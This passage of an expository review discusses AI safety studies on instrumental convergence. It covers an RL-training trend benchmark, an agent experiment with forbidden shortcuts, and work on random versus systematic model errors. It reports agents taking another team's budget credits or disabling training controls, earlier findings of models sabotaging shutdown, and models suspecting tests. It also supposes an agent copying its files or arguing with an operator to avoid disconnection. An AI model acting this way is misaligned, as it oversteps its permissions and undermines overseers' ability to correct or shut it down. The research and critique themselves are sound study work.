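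*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The developers released copies from many stages, so the researchers could give the same 76 tasks to 16 of them. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers. Finally, it was trained by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, where a program could check the result. If rewarding success generally encourages instrumental goals, the rate should have risen during this last stage.

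| Stage of training | Positive responses | Agreement between two judges | Agreement if the second judge had flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 (25.0%) | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After comparing answers | 29 of 76 (38.2%) | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 (46.1%) | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 (22.4%) | 77.6% | 77.6% |
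| Final model | 9 of 76 (11.8%) | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning, then fell to less than half its starting value. Between the first row and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing a positive response and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested it only at the beginning and the end.

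The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. GPT-4o gave the scores in the second column, and the researchers checked them against a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns are nearly identical, which suggests that Gemini flagged almost nothing at any stage. If so, agreement rose on the final model because GPT-4o was flagging less, and not because the responses were easier to classify, as the researchers inferred. We also couldn't use Gemini's scores to confirm the rise and fall or to decide which judge was right. The trend may still be real, since GPT-4o applied the same instructions throughout, but people would have to read a sample of the responses to check it.

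The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words. If the model reasoned for longer later in training, some responses may have ended before it reached a plan, which would lower the rate.

Even if the fall is real, it concerns training on problems with checkable answers. Such training does little to encourage acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because neither would help a model solve an equation. Training on long projects in the outside world might have a different effect. The fall may also show only that the final model is less likely to *write* about such strategies.

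### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

Tests in which a model can act avoid some of these problems, but unclear instructions can still make the results misleading. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that models working through simple maths problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. The models may have interpreted their instructions as requiring them to finish the problems.

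In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) describe this history and try to avoid its mistakes. They gave ten models seven ordinary office tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that were about to end a training run. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the model had to discover it in the files. A program then checked the computer's state to see whether the model had taken the shortcut. They ran each task in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version across all the models.

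| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

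The two rows where the shortcut was allowed best show whether the agents chose means to suit their ends. Permission was the same in both, but agents almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped. If they had merely been imitating stories about rogue machines, the shortcut's usefulness should have mattered less. They also took it much more often when they couldn't finish the task any other way. In most of the cases the researchers examined in detail, the agent tried the official procedure first.

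The models behaved very differently once that procedure failed. In one task, the agent needed another 500 credits to keep a service running. GLM-5.1 took them from another team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Across all eight versions, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Since the same shortcut was open to every model, this supports Turner's view that an agent's behavior depends on its psychology as well as on which plans would work.

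The experiment varied how useful the shortcut was, but the agent's goal was always to complete its assigned job. The experiment therefore shows that some agents choose means by their usefulness, but leaves open whether agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users. When they repeated the blocked version with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed determination to succeed by any means.

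The low rates are only partly reassuring. Each model had 168 runs, and if we treat these as independent, a model that never took the shortcut could still have a true rate of almost 2%. Even at 1%, an agent would take about ten shortcuts in a thousand tasks. The tasks were also short, with no lasting memory and no real users, so an agent had little opportunity to benefit later from resources or its own survival, and long autonomous work would provide more. Outputs from a few models mentioned that they might be in a test, and other models may have detected this possibility without mentioning it.

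### Systematic and random mistakes

The usual picture of a dangerous machine is one that pursues the wrong goal consistently. An AI system could also fail by doing different things at different times for no stable reason. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind by giving them the same question at least 30 times. They divide the error into two parts:

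Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left of the target has high bias, and one whose arrows land all around it has high variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. This was true even when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were less random on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Averaging several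 attempts made the errors less random, but an agent acting in the world often can't try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent. Both findings could be true because the two teams measured different things. A model could rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still make scattered mistakes in a long calculation.

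A model can also become less erratic overall while randomness makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 of each. Variance accounts for 25% of the small model's error and 50% of the large model's, but the large model's variance is only half as high. If the large model were pursuing a goal, it would be better at it than the small one. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers specify the wrong objective in training, bias from that source could come to dominate as models improve.

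Their method needs a correct answer to measure bias, and nobody knows which answers a hidden goal would favor. For open-ended questions about safety, they could measure only how much the responses differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. That makes a rehearsed plan unlikely, but an agent with a goal can also give varied responses. If it wanted to avoid being disconnected, it might ask for more time in one run, copy its files in another and argue with the operator in a third.
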